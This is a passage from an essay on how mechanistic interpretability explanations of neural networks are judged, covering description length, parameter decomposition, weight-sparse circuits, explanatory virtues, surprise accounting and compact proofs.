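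However, this result depends on a code that describes each entry separately. Anyone who knows which entries are active in one dictionary can work out which are active in the other, so an ideal code for the whole list would need the same number of bits for both. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe entries separately because people can't keep track of every combination of features, and so need to be able to understand each one alone, a property they call independent additivity. Their description length therefore includes an assumption about human readers. It also allows for hierarchies, in which a code first records whether an input mentions an animal and, only if it does, whether the animal is a bird. This takes fewer bits than separate entries for "bird" and "other animal", even though more entries are active at once.

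Ayonrinde and Jaburi later credited description length with solving three problems for sparse autoencoders: unwanted splitting, the choice of dictionary size, and the lack of a unique explanation. Their evidence, a toy calculation and results on handwritten digits, is thin for such broad claims. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found more recent evidence of splitting in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, where they trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 entries on a small language model. The number of entries in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, and a further check indicated that the larger dictionaries were splitting features instead of finding new ones. But the researchers didn't use description length to choose between the dictionaries, so its ability to solve these problems remains largely untested on language models.

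*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders. If so, the number of active parts gives no reason to prefer the autoencoder, and description length may favour the neurons because they need no additional dictionary. Researchers who prefer the autoencoder would then have to argue that its features are easier to understand.

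### Building simplicity in

Parameter decomposition applies description length to a network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, try to split the weights into components that meet three conditions. The components add up to the original weights, as few as possible are necessary for any one input, and each is as simple as possible. (They call the first condition faithfulness, but it concerns the weights, not the outputs.)

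The method measures a component's simplicity by the total rank of its matrices. Rank is the number of independent directions a matrix acts on, so a rank-one matrix reads from one direction in the activations and writes to one. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursued the same three properties with a different method.

Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 main weight matrices into rank-one pieces. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were used, with an average of 205 at each position in a text. Making more pieces available did not increase the number used, so this method seems to avoid feature splitting.

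An explanation can get an ideal score for parsimony without reflecting how the network works. For each training input, someone could invent a separate piece that produces the right output and declare it the only one necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the output be preserved when any combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces is removed, not only when all of them are removed at once. The invented pieces fail this test because leaving some of the supposedly unnecessary ones in place would disrupt the output.

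Low rank is an imperfect measure of simplicity. Two unrelated mechanisms that work on different inputs can sometimes add up to one rank-one matrix, and some pieces did appear to have two unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on pieces that are necessary too often, which favours splitting such pieces. They have no reason to believe these measures are the best ones. They also point out that a short description of the weights used on an input isn't the same as a short description of the computation those weights perform.

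The comparison with transcoders shows why researchers must be careful with counts. Bushnaq and colleagues counted active pieces per weight matrix, active pieces per reconstructed MLP output, and total active parameters. Their method achieved a better trade-off between size and accuracy on all three counts, but this advantage disappeared when they trained the methods on matching objectives.

The short descriptions also lose some accuracy. Running the model with only the necessary pieces raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A search for the most damaging way to remove the other pieces produced a divergence from the original model's predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some of the pieces outside the short list therefore matter, at least in combination.

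Another approach is to train a network that is simple from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models in which all but the largest weights are set to zero during training, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. On 20 small Python tasks, their circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string with the correct single or double quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string.

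This approach builds in parsimony, but the paper treats circuit size as "only a proxy" for interpretability. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits to check that they could understand it. Greater sparsity made the models less capable, and the related post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes them as very expensive to train.

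Here too, networks with the same number of nonzero weights can have different description lengths. When the researchers enlarged the network without adding nonzero weights, both its capability and its interpretability score improved. But the larger network takes more bits to specify, because the number of bits needed to say which weights are nonzero grows roughly as *L*₀ log *N*, where *L*₀ is now the number of nonzero weights and *N* is the total number. Similarly, each active entry in Q takes many bits to identify because Q has a million entries.

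It is still unclear how much weight-sparse networks improve explanations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that researchers can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. But *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results of the original work and presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the models' actual computations. If so, a small, easily understood circuit can still be the wrong explanation, even in a network designed to have small circuits.

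### Simplicity depends on the language

In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a problem that affects all of these measures. Scorzato (2025) reviews it in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.

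The first hypothesis seems simpler, because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But suppose a language has "grue" as a basic word, along with "bleen" for the reverse combination. Its speakers would need to mention the date to define "green", so they would find the second hypothesis simpler.

Suppose one explanation is that GPT-2 small answers with the name that occurs once, and another is that it does this on Wang and colleagues' 15 templates but answers with the repeated name everywhere else. The second explanation is longer in English, but a single new word for its rule would make it as short as the first. Tests on those templates could not distinguish the two.

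Scorzato describes a more general trick, which is to define a quantity Ξ so that an entire theory becomes the single hypothesis Ξ = 0. Similarly, a researcher could define "the Mary unit" as all 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit and claim an explanation with one part. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same point about parameter decomposition, where the whole network could count as one component if components were not required to be simple.

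Kolmogorov complexity offers a partial solution. Let *K*ᵤ(*x*) be the length of the shortest program in language U that outputs *x*, and *K*ᵥ(*x*) the same for language V. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

|*K*ᵤ(*x*) − *K*ᵥ(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

This is because a program in V will also run in U with an interpreter for V in front of it. The interpreter has a fixed length, however long the program is, and the same holds in the other direction. So U and V must agree on which of two objects is simpler if the objects' complexities differ by more than 2*c* in either language.

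How much this helps depends on the size of *c*. Suppose *c* is 10,000 bits. If the shortest programs for two explanations are 300 and 500 bits long in U, V could reverse their order. But if the shortest programs for two long records differ by 60 bits per input, the gap after 1,000 inputs is 60,000 bits, and V can't reverse it. The theorem therefore makes comparisons over large amounts of data somewhat objective, but does little for comparisons between explanations short enough for people to read. A contrived language can also make *c* enormous. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so in practice researchers can only find upper limits, for example by compressing a file.

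Scorzato's solution is to restrict the language. A theory must list the basic quantities that people can measure directly, and each measurement must be a value plus or minus an error. One can always define Ξ, but cannot always measure it this way. The complexity of a theory is then the length of its shortest formulation among those that make the same predictions with the same precision.

This might rule out fewer descriptions of neural networks than of physical objects, because a researcher can calculate almost any function of a network's activations, including one contrived to make an explanation look short. A more practical safeguard is to choose the language before comparing explanations, then check whether their ranking changes in another reasonable language.

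### Is a simpler explanation more likely to be true?

There are two main defences of simplicity. The first is that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this view, citing the philosopher Richard Swinburne. A common argument for it is that a complicated explanation can fit the data by accident in more ways, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the explanation is true. The second defence is that simpler explanations are easier to use, even if they are no more likely to be true. A person can remember and apply three steps but not three thousand, whether or not the network really works in three steps.

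The first defence is harder to apply to neural networks than to natural laws, because training normally rewards correct predictions, not short mechanisms. The weight-sparse models can do certain Python tasks with few connections. Dense models with the same overall loss needed about 16 times as many, so they didn't use the simplest adequate circuits, at least when counting connections between the models' own components. The dense circuits might look smaller in another basis. Braun and colleagues themselves say it's unclear whether networks have individual mechanisms to find.

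A method that favours short accounts can produce false ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. The result matched the model's behaviour but hid how the model produced it.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified versions of a network still match it on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, then simplified the second attention layer in three ways. The first kept only the directions along which the layer's activations varied most, and the second replaced similar activations with a single typical one. Both were fitted to a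 sample of training data. The third, which needed no data, made the layer attend only to the highest-scoring position.

With the first method, four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. The simplified versions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that mattered on harder inputs. The third method's simplified model stayed close to the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. A researcher who relied on these simplifications would have underestimated the original model's performance with the first method and overestimated it with the third.

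Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models trained on Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when the model had to repeat an earlier word. In the worst case, simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so simplification doesn't always cause one. The models were still small, and the experiments simplified only one component at a time.

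Like the rule "*x* plus twice *y*", these simplifications matched the network on familiar inputs but not on all new ones. Friedman and colleagues compared each simplification with the network itself, not with a more complicated rival explanation, so their results don't show that the simpler of two equally accurate explanations is usually wrong. The simplification that used no data generalised better than the two that did, which suggests that the data used for fitting caused part of the problem.

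Simple explanations have also sometimes correctly predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs. One of the weight-sparse circuits measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. The full model did make that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. But the researchers had trained the sparse model to have few connections, so they had a reason to expect a simple mechanism. Without such a reason, the main argument for preferring a simple explanation of a network is convenience.

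Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their short lists of necessary pieces are not completely faithful, because the omitted pieces sometimes have a small effect. They think omitting them is usually justified because it makes the description much shorter and changes its predictions in very few cases that anyone is likely to care about.

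## Scope, fruitfulness and other criteria

Two equally faithful and simple explanations can still differ in how much they cover, what they predict and who can use them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to define these further criteria for explanations of neural networks and combine them with accuracy and simplicity in one framework.

### A framework of explanatory virtues

In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework, a valid mechanistic explanation has to meet four conditions: it concerns the network itself and not the system around it, refers to real entities in the network, traces an unbroken causal chain, and makes predictions that a test could refute. Properties they call explanatory virtues make some valid explanations better than others.

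A record of every calculation GPT-2 small performs on the Mary and John sentence meets all four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rate such a record highly for accuracy and precision, but they don't consider it a good explanation because it compresses nothing, treats every input separately and uses no general principle.

They draw the virtues from four accounts of science:

- The Bayesian account favours explanations that make the observed data probable. It comes from Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, who derive several familiar standards from probability theory.
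- Kuhn's account supplies accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.
- The physicist David Deutsch's account adds to Karl Popper's demand for falsifiability (a test could prove the explanation wrong) a demand that the explanation be hard to vary.
- The nomological account, from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, favours explanations that appeal to general laws. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, whereas "everyone on this school board is bald" could be true only by coincidence.

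Deutsch's standard example is the seasons. The claim that they change when Zeus feels like it predicts nothing, so no observation could refute it. In another Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves during her daughter Persephone's yearly visit to the underworld. The myth predicts that winter arrives everywhere at once, which is false, but a believer could substitute other gods without changing any prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains why the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, and changing the details of this explanation would make its predictions wrong.

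### What the formulas measure

Let *x* be the observations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and let P(*x* | *E*) be their probability under explanation *E*.

accuracy = P(*x* | *E*)

precision = average of log P(*x* | *E*)

unification = average of log [P(*x* | *E*) / (P(*x*₁ | *E*) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *E*))]

hard-to-vary score = log accuracy − complexity of *E*

Accuracy is high if *E* makes the observations likely. Precision is high if *E* concentrates its probability on a few outcomes, whether or not they occur. Unification is the part of precision that comes from connecting observations, so that knowing one helps predict another. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score on the last formula.

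Suppose a network does two tasks, and a researcher makes a change that has an even chance of breaking each of them. One explanation says that a shared circuit does both tasks, so they break together or not at all. Another says that separate circuits do them, so they break independently. With logarithms to base 2, the scores are:

| | Shared circuit | Separate circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that both tasks break | 1/2 | 1/4 |
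| Probability that only the first task breaks | 0 | 1/4 |
| Precision | −1 bit | −2 bits |
| Unification | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The shared-circuit explanation is more unifying and riskier, because a single case in which only one task breaks would refute it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo warn that unification can be a vice, since the world may be less orderly than a unifying theory implies. They suggest that conspiracy theorists value connections between facts too highly and simplicity too little.

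Unification also depends on how researchers record the data. If they record whether the first task broke and whether the two tasks had the same outcome, the shared-circuit explanation alone predicts the second item with certainty. Its precision is still −1 bit, but its unification falls to zero. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the same point about doctors' records of temperature and blood oxygen. This resembles Goodman's problem for simplicity, where the ranking also changed with the vocabulary.

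The published formulas for precision also differ in the data they average over. Wojtowicz and DeDeo average over the data that *E* would generate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe precision in the same way, but their formula averages over a general set of possible data. Taken literally, their formula would give low precision to an explanation that confidently predicts the wrong answer, so precision would no longer be separate from accuracy.

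To calculate any of these scores for a real explanation, researchers have to make choices that the explanation doesn't settle. According to Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm, GPT-2 small always prefers the recipient's name. The model does so on 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, and the algorithm gives the exceptions no probability, so its accuracy is exactly zero. Researchers can avoid this by adding an error rate, but the score then depends on the rate they choose. The log accuracy is about −6,000 bits with a rate of 0.7% and about −10,400 bits with 5%. Running a circuit does produce probabilities, but these depend on what researchers substitute for the ablated activations.

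The hard-to-vary score also depends on the sample size, even when the algorithm and the network stay the same. Suppose someone adds a rule to the algorithm that takes 500 bits to write and correctly predicts every exception. On 100,000 sentences, the rule saves about 6,000 bits, so the original algorithm was easy to improve. On 1,000 sentences with the same share of exceptions, it saves only about 60 bits, fewer than the rule takes to write, so the original looks hard to vary.

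The formula also doesn't fully capture Deutsch's idea. Replacing Persephone with a goddess whose name is equally long changes neither accuracy nor complexity, so if ties are allowed, the replacement doesn't count against the myth. If ties aren't allowed, the theory about the Earth's axis fails too, because a word in it can be replaced with an equally long synonym. In *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) turn the same idea into a training method that favours patterns shared across examples over patchworks of separate strategies. But their method concerns what a network learns, not how to compare explanations of it.

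Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a related test for ad hoc additions from the philosopher Samuel Schindler, and it is easier to apply. If someone adds a hypothesis *H* to account for awkward data, its ad hocness is P(*H*) − P(*H* | *E*, *B*), where *B* is background knowledge. For example, dropout gives an independent reason to expect the backup heads that Wang and colleagues appeal to, which might otherwise look like an excuse. If that reason makes the hypothesis more likely, the hypothesis isn't ad hoc by this test, and researchers can see this without knowing the exact probabilities.

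### Ratings of four methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rate four methods by how well each takes account of the virtues. Clustering groups similar inputs or activations and uses a typical member to stand for the group. The others are sparse autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs, which evaluate explanations that other methods have produced. The ratings include these:

| | Clustering | Sparse autoencoders | Circuits | Compact proofs |
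|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces causes step by step | Poor | Moderate | Good | Good |
| Falsifiable | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Appeals to general laws | Poor | Poor | Poor | Moderate |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuits poorly for unification. For circuits, their reason is that researchers mostly study them one at a time and give no special credit to explanations that share components across related tasks. They conclude that the field neglects simplicity, unification and general laws, and they consider compact proofs promising because these take account of many virtues.

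The ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements, based on a rubric of verbal descriptions rather than on the formulas. They apply to methods as typically used, so a particular circuit could do much better or worse. Ordinary sparse autoencoders share a column with those chosen by description length, even though the rubric gives full credit for measuring description length and only partial credit for counting parts.

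The complaint about simplicity also needs some qualification, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that researchers judge sparse autoencoders mainly on accuracy and simplicity. They seem to think the field lacks an agreed and well-founded measure of simplicity.

### Does a finding carry over?

An explanation's scope can be narrow even within one network. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divides four tasks into 32 variants, including seven of the Mary and John task, and finds that a circuit discovered on one variant often doesn't work on another. In all three models tested, for some pairs of Mary and John variants, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. The median overlap between the strongest connections was 0.45 in pairs that failed both ways and 0.54 in pairs that worked both ways, so overlap alone is a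 weak guide to whether a circuit will transfer. Overlap may be more informative in some settings, as *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) links shared circuits to generalization across arithmetic formats.

Two circuits with different heads might still carry out the same algorithm. Anyone who claims that a finding carries over therefore has to say what is supposed to be the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which parts of two networks can correspond:

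- Function: they do the same job.
- Position: they occur at a similar depth.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they interact with other parts in the same way.
- Configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights or activations.

Trott treats the same function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other correspondences as additional evidence. To try out the scheme, Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. If *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1) is the attention that head *h* pays from token *i* to the one before it, the head's score on a text of *n* tokens is

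*R*ₕ = [*A*ₕ(2, 1) + *A*ₕ(3, 2) + … + *A*ₕ(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1).

The study covered four sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size trained from different random seeds. In all four sizes, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The layer where they formed varied more. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly.

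Trott deliberately chose an easy case, a simple kind of head in closely related models. The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between sizes, but curves that all start low and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly anyway. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so the study supports a correspondence in how the heads develop but doesn't establish one in their function.

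*What, Where, and How* (2026) likewise objects that researchers usually treat universality as a single yes-or-no question. It compares models of program code and finds that the ranking of sharing between languages carries over from one model to another, but the amount of sharing doesn't.

Interpretability could look for general laws, which philosophers call a nomothetic approach, or describe particular cases, which they call an idiographic one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want more nomothetic work, and compare cataloguing a model's features to naming beetles without learning how they evolved. In response to the idiographic view, Trott says that researchers do seem to want universal findings, and that such findings would make their work more manageable. Without them, researchers might have to study a few important models and hope that these stop changing. Automated tools could reduce this burden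 by explaining each new model separately, though Trott thinks researchers would still need a vocabulary for comparing the results.

These replies show why general findings would be valuable, but they don't show whether networks have enough in common to provide them. Wang and colleagues' circuit would be just as faithful to GPT-2 small if no other model contained anything similar. Finding a similar circuit in other models could still increase confidence that the original wasn't an accident of one analysis, unless the method makes the same mistake in every model.

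### Intelligibility depends on the user

A finding that holds in many networks is of little use if nobody can reason with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to this requirement in an appendix, where they list as an additional virtue that readers can look up part of an explanation without working through the whole. The philosopher Henk de Regt gives usability a central place. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) describes intelligibility as the value that scientists attach to the qualities of a theory that make it easier to use. Intelligibility depends on the scientists' skills and background knowledge as well as on the theory, so a theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another.

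They offer a test to answer the worry that this makes intelligibility a matter of taste. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Anyone who has learned the three-step algorithm can see that GPT-2 small should answer "John" if Mary gives the drink. Someone who knows how attention heads work can use the 26-head circuit to see that disabling the S-Inhibition heads should weaken the preference for "Mary". Both consequences follow from the model's 124 million weights, but nobody can recognise them by inspecting the weights. De Regt and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in astrophysics, where the model behind a simulation can be so complicated that it isn't obvious which parts shaped the result.

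Passing this test is sufficient but not necessary for intelligibility, and the test suits quantitative theories best. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used more specific tests, asking people to predict a system's output, check a suggested output, and judge whether changing the input would change that output's correctness. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated variables did. The study did not test circuits, but a label like "S-Inhibition head" is a new concept, and it may make an explanation harder to understand than a count of parts suggests.

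Intelligibility is also different from plausibility. De Regt and colleagues require an explanation to fit the evidence and be consistent before it counts as understanding, so a convincing but false story about GPT-2 small would not qualify. Intelligibility also differs from brevity. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats de Regt's account as complementary to the view that understanding is compression. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) applies the same criteria to AI systems as possible scientists, so the users of an explanation need not be human. An explanation with thousands of features might be intelligible to such a system but not to a person.

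### Usefulness as evidence of truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count success on practical tasks as a kind of fruitfulness. Their formula for fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation assigns to data that were unavailable when the explanation was proposed. This formula fits new predictions better than practical success, because a tool based on an explanation can work even if the explanation never implied that it would.

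*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* argues for treating success in applications as evidence. It describes saliency maps that seemed to show which parts of an image a network had used, until researchers got equally convincing maps from a network with random weights. An illusory insight like that should fail when someone tries to use it. The post therefore recommends testing insights on tasks defined without reference to interpretability, such as making a model more honest, and comparing the results with those of the best other methods under the same conditions. Barez, Haklay and colleagues go further, arguing that researchers should evaluate interpretability by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field.

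The post's example shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from a method's success. The SHIFT method trains a classifier to recognise people's professions from their biographies when gender and profession are perfectly correlated in the labelled data. It removes units in a language model that seem related to gender. At first it beat the only reasonable alternative its developers could think of, but deleting gendered words from the biographies turned out to be competitive with SHIFT. Success supports an explanation only to the extent that it would be unlikely if the explanation were wrong. SHIFT might work because it found the model's concept of gender or because it found units that respond to words like "she", and the classifier's success doesn't show which.

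A false explanation can be useful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights were, and a true one can fail to help with a task that seems closely related. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines causal tracing, a form of activation patching that researchers use to locate factual knowledge in a model. The layers it identified didn't help researchers choose which layer to edit when changing a fact, though tracing did help to show which position in the text mattered. The paper suggests that an edit in one layer can override information in another. If so, the success or failure of an edit doesn't establish whether the fact was in the edited layer.

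The choice of task also matters. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that standard machine learning is better suited to problems that people can easily detect from a model's behaviour. An interpretability method that performs worse on such a problem may still be based on a correct explanation.

A new prediction is better evidence when rival explanations don't make it. The weight-sparse circuit for nested lists correctly predicted the model's mistakes on long lists. An account in which the model counts open brackets exactly would not have predicted them. This result supports the circuit more strongly than SHIFT's success supports a claim about gender. SHIFT's result is still more useful, because it produced a better classifier, while the circuit showed that a small model miscounts brackets.

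## Combining faithfulness and simplicity in one score

When one explanation is more faithful and another is simpler, researchers need a way to decide how much faithfulness to give up for a given gain in simplicity. They have proposed several methods, which either measure both criteria in the same unit or test them with a single program.

### Adding two lengths

A two-part code measures both criteria in bits. Imagine sending someone a record of a network's outputs. The first part of the message is the explanation, and the second part corrects whatever the explanation gets wrong:

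total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections.

If the explanation assigns probability *p* to an output, an ideal code uses log₂(1/*p*) bits for that output, so confident and correct predictions need almost no bits. The best explanation has the shortest total code length.

Suppose explanation A takes 100 bits to write down and leaves 50 bits of corrections per thousand inputs. Explanation B takes 400 bits and leaves only 10. (For yes-or-no outputs, that would mean A is wrong about once in 180 inputs and B about once in 1,200.)

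| Inputs counted | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 bits | 410 bits |
| 7,500 | 475 bits | 475 bits |
| 100,000 | 5,100 bits | 1,400 bits |

Explanation A scores better below 7,500 inputs and explanation B scores better above, although the network and the explanations stay the same. With *n* inputs, the total per input is the explanation's length divided by *n*, plus the average correction. The choice of *n* therefore affects how simplicity is weighted against faithfulness, and a larger *n* makes simplicity count for less.

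Researchers can run a network on as many inputs as they like. Wang and colleagues' templates could supply 7,000 sentences or 100,000. If the number of inputs, *n*, grows without limit, the more accurate explanation always scores better, however long it is. To give simplicity any weight, researchers have to set a limit on *n*, such as the number of inputs the network will receive in use.

The comparison also depends on the code used to measure length. If another code cut B's length from 400 bits to 200, B would have the lower total for more than 2,500 inputs. If both terms are in bits, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's hard-to-vary score is the negative of this total, so it has the same problems.

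A two-part code also rewards an explanation for predicting the outputs, even if it gives no reason for them. If a network always answers "yes", the sentence "it always answers 'yes'" needs no corrections and gets an excellent score.

### Surprise accounting

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, proposed a score that avoids this last problem. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines it as

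total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term measures, in bits, how much of the explanation has to be true for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Both halves of the circuit receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

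| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each output, so the surprise is one bit per input. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate lowers the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits per input. The last row explains the behaviour completely. The two halves always give opposite answers, as "*x* and *y*" and "not *x* or not *y*" do, so one of them is always TRUE.

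The explanation in the third row takes 15 more bits to describe than the one in the second and saves only slightly more than that. Someone who stopped as soon as an addition saved barely more bits than it added would therefore miss the best explanation.

The second and third explanations are what ARC calls heuristic explanations. They rest on the assumption that the parts of the circuit behave independently unless someone has pointed out a connection, much as people expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0 because nobody has found a pattern in them. Unlike proofs, they can be overturned by a new discovery.

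Surprise accounting requires an explanation to derive the behaviour from the circuit's structure, unlike a two-part code for the outputs. Saying that the circuit always outputs TRUE doesn't meet this requirement. Inventing a word for "two opposite halves" doesn't reduce the surprise, since the circuit would still have to meet 23 conditions that it could have failed.

But the number of bits each condition adds depends on what the researcher thought possible beforehand. Specifying an OR gate takes one bit because AND seemed equally likely. If engineers usually built circuits from two opposite halves, finding such a circuit would be much less surprising. The total also depends on how many inputs are counted. If only 50 were counted, the one-bit explanation would total about 22 bits and beat the complete one. The obvious number for this circuit is 256, but there is no obvious number for a language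 model.

ARC also gives a rule for when to stop looking for a better explanation. Its researcher made the circuit by choosing one half at random and copying its negation, so the design contained no further structure to find. More generally, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard, a lookup table is good enough for a network that has memorised its answers, provided no other explanation has a lower total.

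### What ARC has done with the idea

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, applies this rule to tiny trained networks. ARC says researchers fully understand a network when they can estimate its accuracy from its structure with no more bits of surprise than training used to select it.

One of the networks has 10 parameters and reports which of two numbers is smaller, with about one mistake in 13,000. ARC's explanation divides the possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the network's answer depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers. The bits add up as follows:

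- 14 for the signs of the parameters and the rough sizes of four of them
- 4 for which weight is larger in each of four regions
- about 22 for the fact that, in the other two regions, the weights agree to within one part in 2,048.

The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation applied during training, though this is only an estimate.

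The method quickly becomes harder to apply as networks grow. ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but not a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC's researchers worked out what several of the larger network's 16 neurons compute, and even built a more accurate network by hand from the same idea, but they could not use this knowledge to estimate the original network's accuracy well. A region-by-region analysis wouldn't help, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the explanation's surprise would exceed the number of bits in the weights.

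ARC now concentrates on a different test, described in *Competing with sampling* (2025). An explanation can be no larger than roughly the size of the network, and it must help a program estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The program must be "mechanistic", which roughly means it may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

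The appeal is clearest for rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to estimate the probability that all three occur together. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

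In an early version of the test, an explanation could pass by simply containing the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring good estimates, on average, across many randomly chosen questions about the network. The test replaces the sum of two lengths with limits on length and time, so someone still has to set those limits and choose the range of questions. It also drops human readability as a criterion, since ARC expects many of these explanations to be incomprehensible to people.

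ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that significantly outperform sampling, but the networks it studies are wide and have random weights. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the explanation has to describe. One researcher at ARC admits that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial case of this problem and has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

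### Compact proofs

Compact proofs replace the estimate with a guarantee. The method has four steps:

1. Researchers study a network and propose an explanation of how it does a task.
2. They write a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a number. The explanation lets the program deal with many inputs at once.
3. They prove that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy.
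4. They run the verifier on the actual weights. The number it returns is a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy.

The proof in the third step must hold even if the explanation is false. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that otherwise an explanation could include a claim of high accuracy and the verifier would simply return that claim.

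Tightness, the bound divided by the true accuracy, stands for faithfulness. Running time stands for simplicity, because the proof is essentially a record of the verifier's run. Two verifiers work without any explanation of the network. One always returns 0, which is quick but useless, and the other tries every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes as long as possible. A good explanation should allow a verifier that does better than a compromise between these two.

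A faithful explanation gives a tighter bound because the verifier has to allow for the worst possible effect of everything the explanation leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) calls this pessimal ablation. Researchers don't have to choose replacement values for the omitted parts, because the verifier always uses the most damaging ones.

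### A network that finds the largest number

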